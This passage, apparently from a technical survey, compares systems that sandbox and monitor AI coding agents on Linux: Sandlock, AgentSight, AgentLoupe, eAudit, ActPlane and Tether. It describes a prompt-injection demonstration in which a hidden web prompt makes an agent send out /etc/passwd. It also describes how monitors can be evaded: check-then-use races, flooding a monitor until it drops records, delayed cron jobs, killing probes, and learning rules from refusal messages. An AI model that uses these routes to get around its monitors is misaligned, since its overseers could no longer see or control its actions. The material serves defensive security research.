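To run a command, Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and then the filter to itself. The child waits until the supervisor is connected before loading the agent's command, so the supervisor doesn't miss the first few calls.

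### One file and one connection

Suppose the operator allows `report.py` to read the directory that holds the spreadsheet and to connect to the company's web server, and turns on nothing else. When Python opens the spreadsheet, the filter lets the call through. The kernel looks up the file's name, and Landlock allows the access if a rule on one of the directories above the file permits reading. Python gets its file number without the kernel switching to the supervisor or any other process.

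The connection takes longer. Sandlock looked up the server's name when the sandbox started and kept the address, so nobody can redirect the script later by changing what the name points to. When Python calls `connect`, the following happens:

1. The filter's result tells the kernel to notify the supervisor. The kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without carrying out the call.
2. The supervisor receives the call's number, its raw arguments, the thread's number and an identifier for this notification.
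3. One argument is a pointer to the destination address in Python's memory. The supervisor copies the address and asks the kernel whether the notification is still valid, because the thread may have ended and an unrelated process may have taken over its number.
4. The supervisor compares its copy with the list of allowed addresses.
5. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of Python's socket (the kernel's object for the connection) and connects it, using its own copy of the address.
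6. The supervisor reports the result to the kernel, which wakes Python and returns the result as if Python's own call had succeeded.

When a policy names only a TCP port and there are no rules about web requests, Landlock can check the connection in the kernel without the supervisor. Wang and Zheng had to send all permitted UDP traffic through the supervisor because Landlock did not cover UDP. Salaün's guide, dated October 2026, lists rules for UDP ports, so a later version of Sandlock could move some of those checks into the kernel. Policies that name a host would still need the supervisor, because Landlock's network rules contain only port numbers.

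### The check-then-use race

Linux lets the supervisor approve the call and tell the kernel to continue, which would save the supervisor some work but create a race. The kernel would read the address from Python's memory a second time, and by then the address might have changed.

Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes this problem in Janus, an early sandbox in which a separate process approved system calls. In his example, the policy allows a program to read `/tmp/foo` and no other file. One of the program's threads tries to open `/tmp/foo`. Janus stops the thread, reads the name and approves the call. Before the kernel uses the name, another thread overwrites it with `/etc/shadow`, the file that stores password hashes on Linux, and the kernel opens that file instead.

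The race also makes the log inaccurate, because an entry written at the moment of the check would show a permitted read of a harmless file. Garfinkel points out that the same races can mislead intrusion detection systems, which watch calls without blocking them.

The race affects only arguments that stay in the program's memory, such as file names and network addresses. Simple values are passed in registers, which the kernel copies as soon as the call begins. The attacker also needs a second thread or process that can write to the same memory. In 2003, relatively few Linux programs had more than one thread, and Janus did not support those that did. A sandbox for coding agents can't exclude multithreaded programs, because common tools such as Node.js start several threads automatically.

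The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* says that the notification mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would still block it after its arguments were changed. The page also says that a program allowed to install its own seccomp filter can bypass the supervisor, because that filter can return a result that takes priority over the notification. A sandbox that relies on notifications must prevent this too.

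### Copying, freezing and leaving out

For connections, Sandlock avoids the race by never letting the original call continue, although it seems at first to be the kind of use that the manual page forbids. Once the supervisor has copied the address, neither it nor the kernel reads the original again, so a thread that changes the original has no effect. Janus had a similar remedy, a kernel module that copied the arguments into kernel memory and made the call use the copy. About a quarter of the module's code did this. Sandlock needs no module because Linux now lets one process duplicate another's socket.

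Starting a program is harder because the call replaces the program running in the calling process. The supervisor therefore can't make the call for that process, and the kernel has to read the arguments again. When an operator wants to inspect the arguments, Sandlock first uses `ptrace` to freeze every thread and process that could write to the same memory. It must also trace the creation of each new process, or one could start unnoticed and change the arguments. On machines whose settings forbid `ptrace`, Sandlock doesn't let the program start.

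Sandlock leaves file names out of the events it offers for inspection and relies instead on Landlock, which checks the file that the kernel has found. An attacker therefore can't evade the check by changing the name after it has been read.

Wang and Zheng tested these protections on only ten cases with known correct outcomes, such as reading outside the permitted directories or connecting to an unlisted host. All ten came out as the policy required. None included an attempt to exploit a race condition, so the argument for the remedies is based on the design.

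### Changing the policy during a task

An operator can supply a callback function, which the supervisor runs while certain calls wait. The callback receives the type of call, the process IDs, some details of the network destination and, when a program starts, its arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it, flag it or tighten the policy for the rest of the run. gVisor's exported trace gives an outside monitor more detail but no way to refuse a call.

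Wang and Zheng give the example of an agent that installs packages and then tests its code. The installation needs the network, but the tests may not. The callback receives an event when the test program starts, and can then withdraw network access without restarting anything. It can't rely on program names, because a callback that refuses `curl`, a common download tool, will miss a renamed copy or a script that does the same job. The arguments help to show which phase the task has reached, while Landlock, the filter and the address list enforce the restrictions.

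An operator can also divide a task into stages with different permissions and connect them by a pipe. For `report.py`, one stage could read the spreadsheet without network access, and a second could post the figures without access to the files. Hidden instructions in a web page might mislead the second stage, but it could not read the configuration file. Sandlock enforces the separation but does not check what passes through the pipe, so the first stage could still send too much.

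bubblewrap and firejail, two widely used Linux launchers, also confine single commands on a workstation. Wang and Zheng put their start-up time at about 30 milliseconds and note that they offer neither a callback nor a list of permitted hosts. Some sandboxes have programmable policies based on eBPF, but loading those programs generally takes administrator rights. To add Sandlock to an existing agent, a developer can wrap each command the agent starts and leave the agent program as it is.

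### What the supervisor costs

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on one workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. The start-up time is the median of 20 runs of `echo`, which does almost nothing. The Redis results are medians of 5 runs, each with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients and 256-byte values.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
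|---|---|---|---|
| Start and run `echo` | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis, writing values (SET) | 75,500 requests/s | 75,200 requests/s | about 76% of no sandbox |
| Redis, reading values (GET) | 73,900 requests/s | 74,200 requests/s | about 76% of no sandbox |
| Redis, slowest 1% of requests | from 0.49 ms | from 0.51 ms | roughly 3 times as long |
| 256-byte message and reply, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

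Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to each start. An agent that ran 100 commands in separate sandboxes would spend about half a second on startup, compared with about 26 seconds if it used a new Docker container for each command. But agents often keep one container for a whole task, as in the runs that Zheng and colleagues measured, and so start it only once. Sandlock needs no container images, and commands use the tools already on the developer's machine.

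Supervision appeared to add little or no overhead in the Redis test, and Sandlock's slight lead in reading values is noise. But the test barely used the supervisor. Wang and Zheng ran it with the default static rules, so the kernel settled the server's ordinary calls and the supervisor handled little more than the opening of the listening socket.

The short-message test measures the supervisor's overhead, because the supervisor handled every message in both directions. Each two-message exchange took 35 microseconds longer under Sandlock, or about 17 per message. That is a little more than the 2.5 to 12 microseconds that *SysComb* found for passing a call to a monitor in user mode, perhaps because Sandlock's supervisor also carries out the call. The slowest 1% of exchanges took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without Sandlock. Wang and Zheng don't state how many exchanges they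 timed.

Sending 75,000 replies a second this way would add about 1.3 seconds of delay for every second of work, so a server that handles one request at a time could not keep up. Wang and Zheng consider the delay immaterial for agents because a call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds. That is reasonable for model calls, but a test suite that sends 100,000 short queries to a local database and waits for each reply would take 3.5 seconds longer if the supervisor handled every query and reply.

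In the invented 90-second task from the background section, sending all 2 million calls to such a supervisor would add about 35 seconds, or 39%. If the kernel settled 99 calls in 100, the supervisor would add 0.35 seconds, or 0.4%. The kernel's own checks would add further time.

Creating processes also takes time. Wang and Zheng started 1,000 sandboxed copies of a prepared process in about 530 milliseconds, or 1,900 a second. They attribute most of that time to the `ptrace` tracking that the callback needs. But switching off the callback raised the rate by only about 30%, saving less than a quarter of the time. Either some of the tracking continues without the callback, or most of the time is spent on something else.

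### What the supervisor misses

Sandlock is fast because most calls bypass the supervisor, which therefore has no record of them. With the static rules from the example, the supervisor could record that `report.py` connected to the web server, but not that the script opened the spreadsheet and the configuration file, or in which order. It also could not record a failed attempt to open the developer's login key, because Landlock blocks that in the kernel.

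Turning on the callback adds events for program starts and file opens, but makes each of these calls wait for the supervisor. The file events still lack names, for the reason given above. If the operator also wants to collect the agent's changes in a temporary copy, the supervisor must follow file operations more closely to redirect them there. Wang and Zheng's list of intercepted calls omits ordinary `read` and `write` calls, so the supervisor gets no copy of the data a program reads from an open file.

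The supervisor's counts can also be wrong. Janus kept its own table of which sockets used TCP and which used UDP. Garfinkel describes how a program could close one socket and move another to its number, which left the table out of date and led Janus to approve a forbidden operation. Experienced programmers had overlooked the mistake for several years. He concluded that a monitor should get such facts from the kernel and avoid keeping its own copy.

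For memory, Sandlock keeps a total of the address space that programs request through the intercepted calls. This total misses some memory use, such as the growth of the main thread's stack. Wang and Zheng think these limits are good enough for accidents, but recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, to guard against deliberate attacks.

### What Landlock can record

The kernel can fill part of this gap. Since Linux 6.15, Landlock has been able to write refused accesses to the system's audit log (Salaün, 2025, *Landlock*). If `report.py` tried to open the login key, the entry would contain the path, the missing permission and an identifier for the sandbox, and related entries would identify the process and the system call. When the last process in the sandbox ends, Landlock can also log the total number of refusals, including those that never reached the log, so an administrator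 can tell whether entries are missing.

Landlock's default logging settings are a poor fit for agents. In an example from *Landlock Trace Events* (Salaün, 2026), a small launcher restricts itself and then executes `cat`, which tries to read a forbidden file. Landlock blocks the read, but by default the audit log doesn't record the refusal because it came after the process loaded a new program. Sandlock starts the agent's commands the same way, so Landlock's refusals would appear in the log only if Sandlock configured Landlock to keep logging after a new program starts.

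The audit log never includes permitted accesses, but Landlock's newer trace events do cover them. According to the *History log of /linux/include/trace/events/landlock.h* (2026), these events entered the kernel source on 21 August 2026, for the first test version of Linux 7.3. One type of event reports every refusal, whatever the audit settings. Another occurs whenever a Landlock rule matches an attempted access, including one that Landlock then allows.

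These rule events may not identify the file a program accessed. In Salaün's example, a program reads `/etc/passwd` under a rule that covers the whole file system, and the printed event identifies only the top directory named in the rule. The corresponding event for the spreadsheet would show only that Python had asked to read something in the permitted directory. Several rules can also match a single access, so a monitor has to combine their events to work out whether Landlock allowed it. Salaün advises turning rule events on only for specific debugging, because a busy program can produce many of them and each one takes time. They add no overhead while they are off.

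Sandlock can't use either source without giving up one of its main advantages, which is that it runs without elevated privileges. Salaün's guide for administrators, also titled *Landlock* (2026), explains that both sources require those privileges and cover every Landlock sandbox on the machine. A developer who lacks them can't read the kernel's record of what it refused.

### Encrypted requests

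When the supervisor approves a connection, it has the address and port but not the data the program will send. Wang and Zheng point out that a program allowed to reach `api.openai.com` might also reach something an attacker controls at the same address. Sandlock can therefore redirect web traffic to a proxy on the same machine, which checks each request's method, host and path against further rules. An operator could allow `report.py` to post to the sales page and nowhere else on the site.

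This works directly for unencrypted HTTP. With HTTPS, Python requires a certificate for the server's name, signed by an authority it trusts, and the proxy doesn't have one. The proxy can issue its own certificate, signed by the sandbox's own authority, and set up one encrypted connection to Python and another to the real server, so that it can read the traffic between them as plain text. Python accepts the proxy's certificate only if the operator has added the sandbox's authority to Python's list of trusted authorities. Otherwise, Python closes the connection.

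For this reason, Sandlock inspects HTTPS only when the operator asks for it and otherwise checks just the destination. Getting programs to trust the new certificate authority may take more than one setting, since some keep their own list of authorities and some accept only a particular server's certificate. The proxy is also sensitive because the access key passes through it in plain text. Its rules don't cover the body of a request, so a permitted post to the sales page could still contain private rows.

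### One kernel for the agent and the supervisor

The supervisor is an ordinary process on the developer's machine, but the agent's programs can't easily tamper with it. Landlock stops a sandboxed program from attaching a debugger to processes outside its sandbox, and Sandlock also uses it to block signals that would stop or kill those processes. These protections don't cover services that act on the program's behalf. Garfinkel warned that a sandboxed program can get a less restricted process to do what the sandbox forbids. Docker's background service is an obvious example of such a process on a developer's machine, since it can start a container outside the sandbox for any program allowed to connect to it. Such services often listen on a socket with a file name. Landlock added a permission to control connections to these sockets in version 9 of its interface, but the kernel in Wang and Zheng's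 tests provided version 7, so Landlock alone could not have blocked such connections on their machine.

The agent's programs use the host kernel directly, which helps compatibility. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node.js, `make` and `pytest` unmodified after granting access to the directories these tools use for temporary files. But direct use of the kernel exposes Sandlock to the kernel flaws that gVisor guards against. An attacker who exploited one could switch off Landlock, take over the supervisor and rewrite the audit log. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources from the threats that Sandlock is meant to stop. They recommend lightweight virtual machines when one machine runs hostile programs from several customers.

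## AgentSight: recording events while the agent runs on

AgentSight lets the agent's program keep running, whereas Sandlock makes it wait for some decisions. AgentSight copies kernel events and the messages between the agent program and the language model, then works out which actions followed from which reply. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (*AgentSight*, 2025) designed it to narrow the semantic gap between what an agent is supposed to be doing and the system calls its programs make. It collects everything with eBPF, so the agent program needs no changes and its traffic doesn't pass through a proxy.

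### Small programs in the kernel

A developer usually writes an eBPF program in a restricted form of C. Before the kernel loads the program, a verifier checks that it will finish and access memory only in permitted ways. The program must also fit within tight limits, such as a 512-byte stack. The kernel then normally translates the program into machine code and runs it whenever the chosen event occurs.

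eBPF programs keep information between events in tables called maps. AgentSight's programs follow the creation of processes, so they can discard events that don't come from the agent or its descendants. Each remaining event becomes a record in a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that a separate process reads.

Developers can attach these programs at several kinds of places. Tracepoints are places the kernel's developers have marked for observation, such as the start of a system call, and they change little between kernel versions. A kprobe can attach to most kernel functions, but a later version may change or remove the function. A uprobe attaches to code in an ordinary program or library.

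*Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer, 2026) explains how a conventional uprobe uses a trap. The kernel saves the original instruction and puts a breakpoint in its place. When the program reaches the breakpoint, the processor switches to kernel mode and the kernel runs the eBPF program. The kernel then executes a copy of the saved instruction, or reproduces its effect, and the program continues. The trap is an extra interruption, but the kernel doesn't have to switch to another process. AgentSight therefore interrupts the agent program in this way to copy messages. It uses tracepoints to follow which process starts which, and kprobes to observe system calls such as `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. Both kinds of probe run when the program has already entered the kernel.

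*bpftime* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured about 3.2 microseconds for a uprobe at the start of a function, 4.0 for one at its return, and 0.15 for a system-call tracepoint. Kariuki and colleagues measured a minimum of 0.51 microseconds for a uprobe on Linux 6.0. Because they used different hardware and reported a minimum, the difference doesn't show how much Linux has improved. bpftime avoids the trap by rewriting the start of the function, which reduced the time to 0.31 microseconds, but its code then runs where the program it monitors could interfere with it.

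AgentSight can use the slower probes because it attaches them to functions that run relatively rarely. If a model's reply arrived in 2,000 pieces, probes at the start and return of the decrypting function would add about 14 milliseconds at the 2023 speeds. In the invented 90-second task, a tracepoint on each of the 2 million system calls would add about 0.3 seconds, not counting the time needed to pass on the records. Zheng, Hu and colleagues don't report a time for kprobes, which AgentSight uses for these calls.

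### From the model's reply to the system call

Suppose the model's reply contains a command for Claude Code to run, `python report.py`. The reply arrives encrypted, and Claude Code calls `SSL_read`, a function in its encryption library, to decrypt it. AgentSight's uprobe copies the decrypted text. The model's service may send the reply in many small pieces, which AgentSight's own process reassembles. A probe on `SSL_write` copies messages to the model before encryption.

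The kernel probes then record the start of the shell and of Python, the opening of both files and the connection to the web server. AgentSight uses three kinds of evidence to link these events to the reply:

- ancestry, meaning that the process descends from the agent program;
- time, meaning that the event follows a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- matching arguments, such as a file name, web address or command that appears in both the reply and the system call.

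The start of Python fits all three. The opening of the spreadsheet is harder to link to the model's reply, which contains only the name of the script. If the script calculates for ten seconds before opening the file, the time window has passed too, and only ancestry connects the file opening to the reply. Ancestry may be enough when the agent runs one command at a time. When several commands are running, it must also show which command each process belongs to, and a long-running helper process may serve more than one command.

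Python commonly uses OpenSSL, one of the libraries AgentSight can probe, so the same method could reveal the script's encrypted request to the web server, along with the access key. Zheng, Yu and colleagues describe the method only for the agent's traffic with the model.

The uprobes work only if the monitor knows where the encryption functions are. The monitor can miss messages from a program that uses an unfamiliar library, or has its own copy of a familiar one built in, until someone finds where to attach the probe. Go programs, for instance, normally use Go's own encryption code instead of OpenSSL. Kariuki and colleagues identify another gap, which is that the kernel installs uprobes only when a program maps a file of code into memory, so it misses code copied there by other means. In both cases the monitor still receives the kernel events, but not the text that might explain them.

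The sandbox also affects what the kernel events show. Under gVisor, they would mostly describe the Sentry. Using process ancestry to link events to the agent also fails when a background service acts for the agent, as Pirch and colleagues found with Docker.

### The 3% figure

Zheng, Yu and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested AgentSight against their own competing system. They used a newer version of Claude Code, a different model and a four-core machine, and averaged five runs.

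| Task | Zheng, Yu and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 to 132.33 s (+3.4%) | 167.14 to 174.70 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 22.54 to 23.64 s (+4.9%) | 100.40 to 102.90 s (+2.5%) |
| Compiling | 92.40 to 92.72 s (+0.4%) | 23.00 to 23.40 s (+1.7%) |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of less than 3% comes from averaging the three percentages in the first column, which gives 2.9%. Overhead exceeded 3% on two of the three tasks. The second column also averages 2.9%, which supports the claim that overall overhead is small, but the results for individual tasks are less reliable.

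Compilation had the smallest overhead in both tests, even though it starts many processes and opens many files, which should give a monitor of kernel events the most work. In the first test, understanding the repository took 4.35 seconds longer with AgentSight. Uprobes alone would have to run more than a million times to account for that, even at the slower 2023 speed. Variation in the model's response time seems more likely to explain much of the difference. Bao and colleagues say that network delays and the number of exchanges with the model can outweigh a monitor's overhead on such tasks. With three or five runs and no reported spread, a difference of a few percent could be mostly chance.

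### A second model reads the trace

After joining the events, AgentSight sends them to a second language model prompted to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. It can consider whether a command makes sense for the task, which is hard to express as a fixed rule.

The timings above don't show the full overhead of the second model's analysis. Zheng, Yu and colleagues name the model's latency and cost as a challenge and say that AgentSight runs the analysis asynchronously, but they give no figure for its time, tokens or price. They also don't state whether the analysis ran during the timing tests. Even if it did, a model running in the background on another machine could use a lot of processor time without delaying the agent. The 2.9% therefore measures only the delay to the agent, and an operator would have to account for the price of the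 analysis separately.

In one demonstration, an agent had to download and build a C project. The project's instructions sent it to a web page with a hidden prompt. Under the pretext of a build step, the prompt got the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the actions as not fitting the agent's task and gave a high score for an attack.

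This shows that the method can work, but one attack is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Zheng, Yu and colleagues also report no false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every network connection would have caught this attack too. The second model may be vulnerable as well, since a trace that includes the agent's prompts can contain the hidden text that misled the agent. The researchers did not test an attack aimed at both models.

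The other two demonstrations were about wasted work. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, six coding agents produced 3,153 events after merging, and the trace showed them waiting for each other and competing for locked files. An asynchronous monitor works well for finding wasted work because an operator can still use the result after the task has ended, but for the stolen account list, the analysis could come only after the data had left.

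### How much purpose shows in the events

Tracee also uses eBPF and, like Falco, checks events against rules. Neither tool has access to the agent's conversation. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, notes that calls such as `connect` and `write` don't show whether a program is sending an email or querying a database. It recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop for controls that have access to the task's context.

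A survey by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, suggests how large this gap is. They collected the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of 1,361 instructions about what an agent should or shouldn't do, 17% concerned only its reasoning, communication or style, and 38% required checking a file's contents. Another 29% could be checked against a single event, such as a command or a network connection. The remaining 16% required a history of events, such as "run the full test suite before committing".

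A monitor that records events but not file contents could therefore check at most 45% of these instructions. It would often also need information about the project, because an instruction to run the test suite doesn't specify the command. Language models did most of the classification, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. The instructions were ordinary development rules, so the percentages don't show how many attacks a monitor would detect.

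### Actions that outlast the agent

AgentSight can miss delayed actions because it relies on ancestry and time. In an attack that Bao and colleagues describe, the agent writes a script and adds it to Linux's hourly jobs. The agent may have finished by the time the system's scheduler starts the script, which then gives an attacker remote control of a shell. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window.

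AgentLoupe handles this by attaching labels to processes, files and network connections. It numbers each prompt and labels the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the label, as do any files they write and any processes that later open those files. When the scheduler reads the job list an hour later, the label links the job to the conversation in which the agent created it. AgentLoupe stores the labels in eBPF maps, so it doesn't require changes to the kernel.

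Bao and colleagues demonstrated this on the scheduled script and on a second attack, in which one session left a harmful instruction in a project file and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks to their source. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it could not trace them, but leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

Full tracking slowed the three tested tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%. Without spreading labels, the slowdowns were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%. The negative result is another sign of how much the measurements vary. Spreading labels added about 1.8 seconds to the 23-second compilation task, which fits the large number of files and processes involved.

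Labels can also spread too far. If a backup program reads one labelled file, everything it writes afterwards could appear to come from the agent. The scheduler could likewise pass its label to unrelated jobs. AgentLoupe starts a new label with each prompt and lets the operator set expiry times and exclusions, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

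*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files and processes in a similar way but doesn't read the conversation with the model. It reports 0.2% to 3.5% added running time and 0.6% to 3.7% more processor time in the kernel. One version of the system stores each label under the process's number. Linux reuses these numbers, so the monitor has to delete old labels before an unrelated process gets the same number. Another version attaches the label to the kernel's record of the process, so the label is deleted with the record.

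Agent-Warden ignores failed file operations to avoid false links in its graph. If `report.py` tried and failed to open a login key, the graph would omit the attempt, even though it might be the clearest sign that something was wrong. Detecting suspicious attempts therefore requires different records from reconstructing how data moved.

### When the buffer is full

*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) measured how many records existing tools lose when they can't keep up with the kernel. It used test programs that made a known number of system calls and compared that number with the number recorded.

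One test used a small two-core machine and a program that imitates a mail server's use of files. Two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF, lost about 66% and 98% of the records of file creations and deletions because they let the program run on when they could not keep up. The Linux audit service, `auditd`, lost none because it slowed the program until recording could keep up, which made the program take about eight times as long.

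On a 12-core machine, Tracee and Tetragon, another eBPF tool, lost about 90% of the records from the mail-server test. Sysdig, a general tool for observing Linux systems, lost about 60%. Sysdig recorded most of the events during a Linux kernel compilation, but Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share there too. The researchers note that the tools' developers may not have intended them to log every relevant call continuously. The tools have also changed since, so the figures are better evidence that this type of tool can lose records than of how much the current versions lose.

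eAudit reduces the loss by sending records in batches. On the 12-core machine, putting a message into the ring buffer and taking it out again took about 0.8 microseconds of processor time, and waking the reading process took 2.9. Doing both for every call would use 3.7 microseconds per call and limit the monitor to a few hundred thousand calls per second. eAudit instead collects p records on each processor core before it puts them into the ring buffer as one message, and wakes the reader after every w messages. If q is the time to queue a message and s the time to wake the reader, then

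buffering time per call = q/p + s/(wp).

With p = 100 and w = 8, this comes to about 0.01 microseconds. In the invented task with 2 million calls, buffering would take about 0.02 seconds of processor time instead of 7.4. Collecting and storing the data take additional time.

Larger batches also leave more records waiting in memory. With N processor cores, up to (N + w)p records can be waiting, or 2,000 on this machine. An attacker who gains control of the system can stop the monitor and destroy them. Sekar and colleagues chose w by multiplying the buffering time by the number of waiting records and finding the smallest result:

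(q/p + s/(wp)) × (N + w)p = (q + s/w)(N + w).

The minimum is at w = √(Ns/q), which is about 6.7 for the 12-core machine. Values between 5 and 10 gave similar results, so eAudit uses 8. It sends the most important events, such as the start of a program, without waiting for a full batch.

eAudit lost no records in any of the tests, even at about 17 million calls per second. The reading process used on average 3.1% as much processor time as the test programs, but the programs themselves took 18% longer. Leaving out three tests designed to make calls as fast as possible, the average delay was 5.8%. eAudit omits the data that programs read and write, so a monitor that copied file contents would have much more to transfer.

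An agent can produce events at a high rate just by compiling a large program on many cores. A hostile program could also flood the monitor deliberately so that records of its actions are lost. AgentSight reduces the load by discarding events from other programs, but this doesn't help when the flood comes from the agent's own processes. Zheng, Yu and colleagues give no count of lost records, and Bao and colleagues give no loss rate for AgentLoupe. AgentLoupe does mark messages it copied only in part, so a reader of the trace can tell that text is missing.

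Batching leaves records vulnerable only briefly, but the monitor itself must also be protected from the agent. *ClawLess* (2026), which also uses eBPF to monitor agents, assumes that every agent will eventually be tricked into acting maliciously and can mount sophisticated attacks. An agent with administrator rights on the same kernel could stop the reading process or remove the probes, so the operator has to withhold those rights or keep the records on another machine.

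### Refusing an action in the kernel

eBPF can also prevent actions. Besides tracepoints, Linux has security hooks at places where the kernel is about to perform a sensitive operation, such as opening a file. An eBPF program attached to one of these hooks can return an error, and the kernel then refuses the operation. This is an inline check. At the file-opening hook, the kernel has already found the file, so changing its name in the program's memory no longer has any effect.

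Tetragon uses eBPF for both monitoring and enforcement. Operators write rules that specify a kernel event, the conditions to match and the response, which may be to record the event, make the operation fail or kill the process. Killing the process is less certain to prevent the operation than making it fail, because the operation may already have happened, depending on where the probe is attached.

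Unlike AgentSight's analysis, a check at a security hook has to finish while the agent's program waits. ActPlane, which has the same lead developer as AgentSight, shows what this can cost. It compiles rules for agents into tables that eBPF programs check, and it follows data with labels. Zheng, Wu and colleagues measured these median times, in microseconds, when no rule blocked anything:

| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
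|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a process | 48.94 | 52.06 | 74.05 | 69.33 |
| Start a program | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Connect to a network address | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

With 100 rules, ActPlane added about 13 microseconds to opening a file. That is close to the 17 microseconds per message that Sandlock's supervisor added, even though ActPlane decides without switching to another process. A long list of rules can cancel most of the time saved by checking inline.

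Whole tasks slowed down less. With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to a replay of an agent's recorded tool calls and 6.5% to compiling the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. The replay left out the model's variable response time, so it is a cleaner test than the AgentSight timings, but Zheng, Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only three times. They didn't measure recording alone, so the figures don't show how much of the overhead comes from the ability to refuse actions.

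ActPlane also uses a language model, but mostly before the task. A coding agent translated 607 of the developers' instructions into rules for an average of $0.028 each, and the kernel can then apply them without calling a model. In a test with 114 recorded violations, ActPlane detected 77%, while three tool-call monitors detected 34% to 40%. The difference came mainly from actions hidden in scripts or other files. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of 76 permitted cases, mostly because the rules were too broad.

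An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way. The agent went on to comply after 31% of the detected violations when ActPlane returned only a generic error, and after 98% when the message included the broken rule and what to do instead. This feedback helps an agent that has made a mistake, but a hostile agent can also use it to learn which rule to get around.

Not every machine can use these checks. Sekar and colleagues found that Ubuntu, for example, didn't enable the security hooks for eBPF by default, and they used only tracepoints in eAudit so that it would run on a standard kernel. An operator who can't change the kernel's settings may therefore be able to record an action with eBPF but not block it at these hooks.

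## Tether: tracing a command in a disposable copy

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that work in a terminal, where a short command can start a script whose effects don't show on the command line. The system runs each shell command on a temporary layer over the real files, records the command's system calls, works out what the command did, and then keeps or discards the file changes. This allows file changes to be judged after the command has run but before they reach the real files. A monitor that checks each call has to allow or block it before the rest of the command has run, while one that reads the records later may be too late to prevent a harmful change.

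### Running a command without changing the files

The temporary layer uses OverlayFS, a Linux file system that combines a read-only lower layer and a writable upper layer into what programs see as a single set of files. When a program changes a file, OverlayFS copies it to the upper layer and changes the copy, a technique known as copy-on-write. When a program deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original. Deleting the upper layer discards all the changes, and merging it into the real files makes the changes permanent.

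Tether builds on `try`, a tool that offers this choice to a person. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, give the example of a clean-up script, written by a language model, that can delete everything the user has permission to change if it starts from the wrong place. Under `try`, the user gets a list of the deletions and can discard them. The tool is meant for accidents, and its developers exclude programs that deliberately try to get around it. Tether assumes that the agent may be hostile, so it adds a monitor and a policy:

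1. Tether starts the command in the temporary layer. `strace`, a standard Linux tool based on `ptrace`, records the system calls of the command and the processes it starts.
2. A proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether checks the actions recorded up to that point, and the proxy then forwards or drops the request.
3. When the command ends, Tether translates the trace into general actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
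4. If the policy permits every action, Tether merges the changes into the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In Sistla and colleagues' example, the file `servers.csv` contains a company's inventory. The agent may read it for local checks but may not send it to GitHub. The agent may send GitHub a status report, `report.txt`. Tether labels each file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, from least to most strict. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public.

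| Command | Action Tether infers | Report's label at that point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to GitHub | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | Changes to Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Refuse |

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that considers only the command and its destination has to treat them alike. Tether can tell them apart because the copy changed the report's label. When a process combines source files s₁ to sₙ into a file d, the new label is

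label(d) = max(label(s₁), …, label(sₙ), label of d's directory),

where max picks the strictest label. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label passes along both times. Copying a public template over the report would make it Public again.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon that searches a log of earlier events. Dogwood keeps no labels, so its rules need a separate pattern for each chain of copies. With five operations that can copy data, chains of up to three steps need 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 patterns, and a chain of four steps would still get through. A broader rule could block uploads of any file written after a program read the inventory, but it would also block unrelated reports.

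Tether also keeps a label for the agent. If a command prints a Sensitive file, the text enters the model's conversation, and the model could repeat it in a later command. Tether therefore raises the agent's label to Sensitive, along with the labels of files that later commands write from the conversation. The agent's label can't fall during the task, because Tether has no action that lowers it.

### Why the monitor has to assume the worst

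A trace shows that a process read one file and wrote to another, but not what it did with the data in memory. Tether therefore keeps a list of all the files each process has read and passes the list on when the process sends data to another process. If a process reads `a.txt` and then writes to `b.txt`, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the process wrote only today's date.

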